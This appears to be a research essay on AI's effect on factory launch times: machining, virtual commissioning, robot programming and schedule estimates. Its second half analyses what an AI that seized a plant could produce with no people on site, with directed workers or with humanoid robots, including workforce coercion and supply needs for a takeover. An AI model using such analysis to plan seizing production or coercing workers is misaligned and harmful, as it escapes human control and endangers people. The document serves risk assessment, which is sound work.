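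Some researchers want AI to run the machines as well as program them. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes AI agents running a simulated six-module factory through nine production challenges. The agents diagnosed faults without specific instructions for doing so. But they controlled each module by calling functions its builders had already provided, so they stayed within the factory's design range.

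### Robot programs

Only one of these studies compared engineers with and without AI in an ordinary workplace, and it found that AI made them slower. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed four experienced programmers at AKE Technologies, a German company that builds robot systems, on two days eight weeks apart. All the tasks used simulated robots, and they included adapting old code, reversing a robot's path and stacking batteries. The programmers finished 14 of 21 tasks in time without AI, but only 4 of 21 with it.

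The programmers had the AI make every change, even adding a comma. It often responded by rewriting large parts of the code, and in long conversations it drifted away from correct earlier versions. It did best at writing many similar movements between a list of positions. One programmer finished that task in 15 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for a similar task without AI.

This result partly reflects a fairly weak model, GPT-OSS 120B, and programmers who mostly had little experience with AI. The study used this model because AKE's confidential customer data has to stay on the company's own server. A stronger model could do much better, but it would still see only the code and not the conditions in the real robot cell, which was one of the programmers' complaints.

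AI can correct some of its programming mistakes if it can run the program in a simulator. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a language model connected to RobotStudio, the simulation software that AKE also uses. Programs that looked plausible failed because the robot couldn't reach a point, released a part in an unsuitable position, or moved unsafely while recovering from an error. The simulator's messages helped the model fix such problems. An engineer still had to prepare the virtual cell, and an expert had to supervise.

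*RoboBallet* (2025), the motion planner for groups of robot arms, learned from randomly generated layouts. Its developers suggest using it to compare layouts or to replan when a robot fails. Both uses require an accurate model of where everything is.

### Machining programs and fixtures

Before a part is machined, a programmer decides which sides to cut it from, picks the cutters and speeds, and calculates the path of each cut. *MillBill* (2026) divides this work between a language model, which adjusts the operations and tools, and conventional geometry software, which calculates the paths, simulates the cutting and reports errors. It was tested on 100 parts and compared with language models that wrote all the code themselves.

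| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| MillBill, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.5% |
| MillBill, without a language model | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% | 39.0% |

MillBill's results came almost entirely from its geometry software, and the language model added less than half a percentage point. GPT-6 Astra came close to MillBill's results without that software, even though it had a budget of only $2 per part and no feedback on its programs. MillBill took an average of 16 minutes per part. Many of the programs toolmakers need may therefore soon take minutes to write.

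A part that scores 97% can still be scrap if the other 3% of its surface includes the seat for a bearing, so the score isn't the share of parts that would be usable. A machinist can remove leftover material with another pass, but can't put back metal that the machine has cut away.

*MillBill* did all its cutting in simulation and did not model how to clamp the part, so its software could approve a program that would drive the cutter into a clamp. *CNCGEN* (2026) draws on more practical data, with about 50,000 synthetic machining jobs and 800 records of real ones set aside for testing. Its system left less excess material and made fewer overcuts than the methods it was compared with.

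Clamping is part of fixture design, which researchers seem to have tested much less. *OfficeTown* (2026) includes a task in which an AI agent designs two different fixtures for the same part. The agent receives a 3D model, limits on the fixture's size, and figures for load and friction. It produces the geometry, calculations, drawings and a technical note, which evaluators mark against 18 criteria. The documents don't specify whether holes in the part can be used to position it, so an agent that assumes they can might produce a neat but unusable design. The part is invented, and the task doesn't include building the fixtures.

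### Simulating a line before building it

Engineers can test control software on a simulated line while toolmakers and installers are still working on the real one. This is called virtual commissioning, and its time savings are the best documented of any part of the launch.

Wünsch reports an experiment in which 60 people programmed the PLC of a small can press with 10 motors and cylinders and 17 sensors. Half of them could test their software on a simulated press first. When this group moved to the real machine, their software met 84% of the requirements on average, compared with 37% for the other group. They also spent about 75% less time commissioning the real press and about 15% less time on the whole job.

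The job took only about two and a half hours, and the people with the simulation received a finished model of the press. On a real project, building the model can use up much of the time saved. According to *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* (2006), an article about the experiment, the time saved on real projects can't be measured because commissioning is so unpredictable. Wünsch adds that a company can't carry out the same project twice, once with simulation and once without.

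Company reports give similar results, though firms mostly publish their successes. PIA Automation, which builds production lines, used virtual commissioning when it increased output on an existing line for the car industry. This cut downtime from nine weeks to three, according to hitech.at's *More competitiveness through virtual commissioning*. A case study by Siemens, which sells the software, reports that the automation company Wipro PARI reduced rework by 40–50% but delivery time by only 5–10%. As in the experiment, total time fell by much less than the work that simulation directly affects.

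Virtual commissioning also takes time, around six weeks for Volkswagen's production lines according to Siemens' *Full speed on the production line*. Much of the difficulty is that engineers keep the PLC program and the model of the moving parts in separate software with incompatible data. *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (Diekmann, Nitzler et al., 2026) proposes using AI agents to match the two, with engineers still involved.

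A much simpler simulation may be enough for early decisions. *Rapid Modeling Architecture for Lightweight Simulator to Accelerate and Improve Decision Making* (2025) reports that a simplified simulator cut the time needed to model a rail car factory by 78% compared with a commercial program. Such a model can help managers compare factory plans, but engineers need more detail to test whether a clamp closes before a robot starts welding.

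### Why a program can fail on the real line

A simulation includes only what somebody has put into it. Kim and colleagues, for example, modelled how long machines take to respond, but not the forces between parts or how parts bend. They also haven't compared their simulated machines with measurements from real ones.

A new batch of steel may spring back slightly differently in the press, which moves a hole far enough for a locating pin to miss it. Cameras and better software can deal with some of this variation between parts. An article from the journalism school at CUNY reports that Path Robotics sells welding robots that can detect differences between parts and adapt to them. The American shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls plans to use them for jobs that it does only once.

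Equipment also wears. Suppose a new gripper closes in 0.3 seconds and the program allows 0.4 seconds before the next movement. The program works in simulation and on the first day, but if worn seals later slow the gripper to 0.5 seconds, the robot moves before it has gripped the part. Similarly, a blunt cutter pushes harder against the metal and bends more.

Small calibration errors grow with distance. If a fixture sits 0.1 degrees out of line with the computer model, a hole 1.5 metres from its pivot will be about 2.6 millimetres from its programmed position. Machine tools have errors of their own. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) mentions motors that lag behind their commands and spindles that don't turn perfectly true. Even a correct machining program can cause a collision if the fixture or the size of the raw material has changed.

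Changes to a production line often go unrecorded. An electrician who replaces a broken sensor at night might connect it to a spare input and never update the drawings. A program based on those drawings would wait for a signal that never comes. An AI can't detect the change from the plant's files, so it needs readings from the line and sometimes a person to look inside the control cabinet.

Wünsch cites a 1990 estimate that engineers can test about 80% of a line's functions in advance. They still have to tune the motors and adjust the sensors on site. AI could analyse the measurements and suggest what to try next, but somebody has to run the line again after each correction.

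### An illustrative schedule

Suppose a launch takes 12 weeks of engineering, 14 of toolmaking, 6 of installation and 8 of commissioning, one after the other. These numbers are invented, but commissioning's 20% share of the total is in the middle of the range that Wünsch cites.

| Stage | Without AI | AI does the engineering | AI also halves commissioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 12 weeks | almost 0 | almost 0 |
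| Toolmaking | 14 weeks | 14 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Installation | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Commissioning | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| **Total** | **40 weeks** | **28 weeks** | **24 weeks** |

Even if AI did all the engineering almost instantly and halved commissioning time, 60% of the original time would remain. Near-instant engineering is an extreme assumption, given the scores above, and halving commissioning time is more plausible but still ambitious. If software faults take up 63% of commissioning and engineers can catch 80% of them in simulation, commissioning time falls by about 50%. The experiment saved more, 75%, possibly because a small can press needs little mechanical adjustment.

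Toolmaking now takes more than half of the schedule. AI could shorten toolmaking by writing the machining programs, but the cutting and trials would remain.

AI's overall effect therefore depends heavily on how much tooling the product needs. A robot cell that needs only 3D-printed gripper fingers might require one week of toolmaking. The same two improvements would then cut the launch from 27 weeks to 11, or by 59%. If a new car needed 40 weeks for its body dies, the improvements would cut its launch from 66 weeks to 50, or by 24%.

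AI also saves less time when the stages overlap. If toolmakers started halfway through the engineering, the launch would take 34 weeks without AI, so AI would save 10 weeks instead of 16. Mistakes can also reduce the saving. If commissioning reveals a flaw in the AI's design and toolmakers need four weeks to remake a fixture, the launch takes 28 weeks instead of 24, which cancels the gain from faster commissioning.

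## Could a seized plant make anything new without human engineers?

An AI in control of a plant with no people in it could make very little that was new. A machining shop could cut a new part from metal already loaded in the machine, but a car body line or a chip factory could at most continue making existing products until it ran out of parts or needed maintenance. The plant could do much more if ordinary workers stayed and followed the AI's instructions. In that case, the lack of toolmakers and electricians would probably limit it more than the lack of engineers, who do much of their work at a computer. Nobody seems to have tested any of this, so these conclusions are inferences from how companies launch new products.

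### What the AI would have

Suppose an AI controls a plant's computers and wants a product that the plant's builders didn't plan for. It has the drawings, programs, recipes and maintenance records, and it can send new instructions to the machines. Suppose also that it does desk work as well as the best human engineers, which is more than the published tests show. It still can't pick anything up except with the machines already there, so a lot depends on who else is on site:

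- nobody
- workers who follow the AI's instructions, but no engineers
- general-purpose robots that can do physical work about as well as skilled people.

The plant would also depend on its suppliers. An AI that seized one plant in a working economy might still receive steel, gases and dies. If a wider takeover had stopped production elsewhere, the plant would have only what was in its storerooms. The table below assumes that suppliers still deliver, and all its entries are inferences.

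| Plant | Nobody on site | Workers but no engineers | Robots as capable as skilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car body line | more of the same bodies, until the parts at the line run out | any existing model; a new body only with new dies and fixtures | a new body or a new kind of product, after months of toolmaking and installation |
| Chip factory | some of the wafers already in progress, until tools need maintenance | new designs on the existing process; a new process would need other tools and long experiments | the same, with a better chance of installing other tools |
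| Machining shop | a new part, until the loaded metal runs out | a wide range of new parts, but few complete products | the same, including tooling for other plants |
| Flexible robot cell | a variant, until a feeder empties or a part jams | a new product of suitable size, once its grippers and fixtures exist | the same |

### An empty plant

A car body line with nobody on site would probably stop within hours. Its robots can weld any model for which they have programs and fixtures, but somebody has to keep bringing stamped parts to the line. The copper tips of the welding guns also wear out. If a tip lasts 5,000 welds, a robot that makes 15 welds on each body, at 60 bodies an hour, wears it out in about five and a half hours. Some lines replace tips automatically, but people have to restock the supply. Even a line that kept going would produce only empty shells, because people do most of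 the work in final assembly.

A few of the hundreds of robot arms in a car plant might help rebuild it, but the arms couldn't do the whole job. ReconCell's robots repositioned their own fixtures, but the researchers had designed those fixtures for a robot to move. An arm in an ordinary body shop is bolted to the floor, holds a welding gun and can reach only a few metres, so it can't fetch a new fixture from the loading dock or connect its air supply.

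A chip factory looks more promising, because overhead vehicles already carry the wafers between tools. The AI could finish products for which the factory has masks and recipes, but only if the tools kept working long enough. If each tool runs two weeks on average before it needs a person, and the stoppages are random, about 5% of the tools would still be running after six weeks (*e*⁻³), which is about the shortest time a chip on an older process spends in the factory. A wafer needs at least one working tool of every kind, so a wafer started on the day the staff left would almost certainly never be finished. If the average were ten weeks, 55% of the tools would still be running and some wafers might get through. These averages are invented, but chipmaking tools do need regular cleaning and new parts.

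In a machining shop, the AI could make something new without any help. Some shops run machines unattended overnight, with a changer that feeds them pallets of clamped metal. If the metal is big enough and the right cutters are in the machine, the AI could write a program for a different part and cut it. A machine with 20 loaded pallets could make 20 of these parts. But the AI couldn't turn a part over to cut the side that the clamps cover, and it would have nowhere to send the finished parts for assembly.

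The flexible robot cell might manage a variant. ReconCell's cell switched between two headlights in minutes without human help, but only because the team had prepared both. An untried arrangement of familiar parts is much harder. None of the teams in Japan completed the surprise product, even though people could restart the robots after they dropped a screw.

Safety systems would shorten all of these runs. Guards and sensors stop machines when something is out of place, and somebody usually has to check in person before the machines restart.

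### Workers without engineers

People on site would remove most of these obstacles. They could refill feeders, replace worn parts, clear jams and tell the AI what had gone wrong. Good instructions might also make them faster. In the Slovak machine changeover described earlier, the setter lost the most time looking for a document and waiting for an inspection. An AI that had the document and could guide the inspection might avoid most of that delay.

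An experiment with a robot dog gives some idea of how a seized plant could make something new without human engineers. Anthropic had its AI model Claude Opus 4.7 program the dog to do tasks that teams of people had attempted earlier. On every task that at least one human team had completed, the model was at least ten times faster. The researcher on site needed very little skill to plug a laptop into the dog, enter the first prompt and approve the model's commands. But the dog was a finished product with a socket for a laptop, and most of the work of launching a new product in a factory takes more skill than that.

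How much a plant could do therefore depends on which workers remain. If they include toolmakers, electricians and maintenance technicians, the AI lacks only the engineers, whose work it can do best. If only assembly workers remain, it also lacks people who can wire a control cabinet or correct a die. With a camera and an earpiece, the AI can tell a novice which surface to grind, but not how the tool should feel. The Windsor minivan plant needed hundreds of electricians, so a few experts among the workers wouldn't be enough for a large retooling.

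A car plant with a full set of skilled trades could probably launch a new model without human engineers. The workers would still have to wait for the dies and fixtures, then install them and build trial bodies. Even if the engineering were instant, the launch would still take most of its usual time.

The quickest way for a car plant to make a different kind of product might be to assemble it by hand, without using the body line. GM's ventilator project in Kokomo needed benches, hand tools and a large workforce, but no automated line. An AI could do some of what Ventec's engineers did, such as writing the instructions and answering questions. It could also redraw the plans so that inexperienced workers could follow them, as Ford did for the B-24. The product would need a proven design and parts that suppliers already made. A simple drone might meet these conditions, but a humanoid robot would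 be much harder because so many of its parts are new.

A chip factory with its technicians still in place could make chips to new designs, since these mainly need new masks and small changes to recipes. The AI would be well suited to analysing the measurements. Developing a new process would be much slower, even for a brilliant AI, because the results of each change take a long time to arrive. If the process needed different tools, the plant would also have to get them from companies that probably send their own specialists to install them.

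The machining shop would gain the most. A worker can put a block of metal in a vice, turn it over between cuts and measure the result, which lets the shop make most shapes within the machine's size limits. The shop could also cut gripper fingers for a robot cell or fixtures for a body line, so an AI that controlled several plants could use it to supply tooling that the others lacked.

ReconCell's trials are the best guide for the robot cell. They took weeks, mostly because each product needed new hardware. An AI could design the fingers and fixtures while a worker printed and fitted them. It might match or beat the researchers' times, but they had the advantage of having designed the cell themselves and working on it in person.

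### Robots in place of workers

If robots matched skilled workers, a plant without people would be about as adaptable as one with them, but the robots of late 2026 would mostly extend what the plant could do with its existing tooling. In a trial that Google DeepMind announced in November, humanoids picked loose metal brackets from bins and sorted them into containers on Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany, with 96% success (Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026)). DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the same month, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported tests of general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61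 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor every time, but no model got all the laundry into a washing machine, and the models put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Robots like these could perhaps bring parts to a body line or load metal into a machine tool. Neither test involved installing a fixture, wiring a sensor or finding out why a car body was out of shape, so the tests give little reason to think robots could replace a plant's installers yet.

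According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google thinks automating the sorting work would leave technicians more time for complex building tasks, so it doesn't present its robot as a replacement for installers either.

Robots may learn to take equipment out before they learn to put it in. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an earlier model unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Google has since replaced that model, and a light bulb is a poor proxy for a framing station. But the difference makes sense, because a robot has to line up the threads only when it screws the bulb in. Help with removal would save little time, though, since people removed equipment quickly at Fremont and Louisville.

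An AI would also need enough robots in the right place. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They say most of these robots can't do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. If converting a plant took 1,000 capable humanoids, that would equal about 6% of the number made in 2025. The number of robots may therefore soon stop being the main obstacle, at least for a single plant.

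Toolmaking would still take time, because robots can't make a milling machine cut a die much faster and machine tools can often run at night already. Robots can carry dies to presses, and their ability to work at night would help with installation and trials.

### Would AI-directed workers be enough?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, predicts that AI will start by directing human workers, because this requires smarter AI but not better robots. Fully autonomous robot factories would come later, followed by nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at a very small scale. In the first phase, workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. AI could also help run whole factories better and coordinate people on complicated projects.

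Forethought guesses that this could increase total physical output about tenfold. The estimate multiplies gains of about 2 times from more productive workers, 3 times from better-run organisations and 2 times from more people doing manual work, which gives 12 before rounding.

A single seized plant would get much less of this gain. The last factor comes from office workers across the economy moving to manual jobs, so the estimate for a plant with no new recruits falls to 6. The factor of 3 compares the best firms with the average, but the best firms may also have better equipment, which an AI can't supply by giving advice. If machines limit a body line to 60 cars an hour, more skilful workers won't raise its output to 360.

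AI direction might still be valuable during a conversion, when people often wait for each other. In 1942, for example, an AI with access to every shop's schedule could have moved jobs from overloaded die shops to idle ones. Forethought is therefore probably right that AI could make existing workers much more productive before robots could replace them. The gain would be larger where poor planning causes the delay than where everybody is waiting for a die.

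The workers would also have to cooperate. Forethought describes a change that companies adopt openly, and says its speed would depend on regulation and human adaptability. Workers in a seized plant could go home. They might stay if they needed the wages or didn't know who was giving the instructions, but the history of factory conversions doesn't show how likely that is.

Forethought's estimate for the next phase has a similar problem. It suggests that robots and other productive machines could double in number in about a year with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour. One of its two methods starts from American manufacturing, whose buildings and equipment are worth about twice what the sector adds in value each year. That implies a doubling time of about two years, which better management by AI might cut to one or less. But this method assumes that all equipment can make more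 equipment. A framing station counts towards the total, although it can only make car bodies. Existing factories would need time to be converted before they could contribute to the growth.

### Can AI learn what the staff knew?

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology at Understanding AI. They disagree about when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without any human labour. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

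Full self-sufficiency is a much higher bar than converting one plant, but the two sources disagree about the role of workers' know-how, which matters for both. Lee imagines that everybody in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it "quite possible" that the rest of humanity would take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of those workers knew things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

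An AI that controlled a fab's computers would have the recipes, the maintenance records and years of measurements, so it would start out knowing more than Lee's newcomers, including many of the settings in his example. It might not know why an engineer had chosen those settings, but it could keep using them. Decades therefore seems too pessimistic an estimate for restarting an existing process with skilled technicians on site. Lee also says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view on whether this kind of expertise is what limits it.

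Good evidence supports a weaker version of his argument. Intel's engineers couldn't tell which details of their own factories mattered, and Consolidated's drawings left gaps that only its skilled workers could fill. Texas Instruments had its own process and offered jobs to Micron's staff, but still needed over a year to start production in Lehi. An AI without any experienced people would probably take longer, especially with a process that wasn't documented in the plant's files.

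Cotra's first reply to Lee is that companies will already have trained AI on this tacit knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable. Lee doubts that replacing the workers would make a fab much faster. Cotra answers that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helps build and staff new fabs would be valuable.

Cotra's argument is fairly convincing for jobs that people do every day in a valuable industry. It is weaker for conversions, which happen rarely and differ each time, so an AI has much less to learn from. It is also weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies may have little reason to train AI on all the obscure steps behind a chip. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these steps. She compares them with language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing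 at around the same time because their training was broad.

Her other reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do a new job badly at first and then learn it by trial and error. Robots are already starting to do this. In the humanoid tests, Artificial Analysis gave each model five practice attempts at a task and let it keep only the notes and code it had written. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint an impressive picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations.

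A painting shows its faults as soon as it's finished. Factories differ enormously in how long a trial takes:

- A robot that needs two minutes to try inserting a part can try 30 times an hour.
- A machining shop may learn from a test part on the same day.
- A toolmaker may need days or weeks to correct a die before the next trial.
- A fab that waits two months for finished chips gets six rounds a year.

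The fab can test many settings in each round, and a more intelligent AI could choose better tests, so six rounds might achieve a lot. But the AI has to wait for each round's results before using them to plan the next. Mistakes also cause longer delays in some plants than in others. A robot that drops a plastic part can pick up another, but if it breaks the only fixture, it has to wait for a toolmaker.

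Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for the robot cell and the machining shop, where an AI could probably learn a new product quickly with somebody there to help, while Lee's is strongest for a new chip process. A car body line is in between, because engineers can measure a body soon after changing a fixture but have to wait much longer for a new die.

### Better brains or better bodies?

Cotra and Lee also disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is mainly a lack of intelligence, while Lee points to hands that can't match human touch, high repair costs and motors that wear out. If Cotra is right, a software update could make robots already in a plant useful as installers, whereas Lee's view implies that somebody would have to build better robots first.

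Recent progress supports Cotra's view. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks how well AI systems control robots on five sets of tests. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks improved greatly after a year of no measurable progress. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of systems built specifically for robots. However, robots remained slow, and most tasks on real robots were unsolved.

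An AI model that reasons well in conversation won't necessarily judge physical situations well. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models the same everyday situations in writing and as controllers of a simulated robot. The models behaved well almost every time in writing, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. The tests were designed to provoke failures, so they don't show how often this would happen in practice. In a factory, a similar error might be a robot following a correct installation plan at the wrong station.

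Bhamidipaty and colleagues also cite past forecasts that give Lee some support. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Tesla's trouble with fragile robot hands is more recent evidence that software isn't the only problem.

Poor durability is a bigger obstacle to replacing the whole workforce than to converting one plant. Lee describes a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. He accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could manage with ones like that by constantly repairing or replacing them. A plant with 500 such robots would have about 70 breakdowns a day. That would be far too expensive for an ordinary company, but an AI that badly wanted the product might accept the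 expense for a few months, as long as spare parts kept arriving.

A seized plant would also need people to supply its parts. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces, working alongside millions of robots, could sustain a population of AI systems. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile to do the work its machines can't. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks the number matters because, if it fell to thousands or hundreds, that many coerced or willing people could be enough for a takeover.

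An AI trying to make humanoids in a car plant would face the same problem on a smaller scale. It would need precision gearboxes called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 per robot, depending on the design. They calculate that the world's output of the two scarcest types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A body line can't make reducers, so the AI would have to keep buying them or take over another plant with much the same staffing problems.

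### How long it might take

Denain and Rivière's estimate of 6–10 months to refit a car plant doesn't apply directly to any of these cases. They assume an ordinary human workforce, including engineers, and leave out direction by a superintelligent AI and robots that build more robots. An AI that planned better could finish sooner than they estimate, but a plant that had lost its specialists could take longer, and one with no workers might never finish.

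Their staffing figures give some support to the idea that workers could manage without engineers. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Most of these jobs wouldn't require very advanced skills, and people could train for them during the year or so of construction. But a project with plenty of workers can still have to wait for a few specialists, and Louisville has taken more than ten months even with all of Ford's engineers available.

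Therefore, 6–10 months is an optimistic guess for how long a plant with skilled workers, an AI and no engineers would take to start making a new car or another product that needs a new automated line. A simple product that people could assemble by hand might take only a month or two, as the ventilators did, if the AI had a proven design and suppliers were willing to send the parts.
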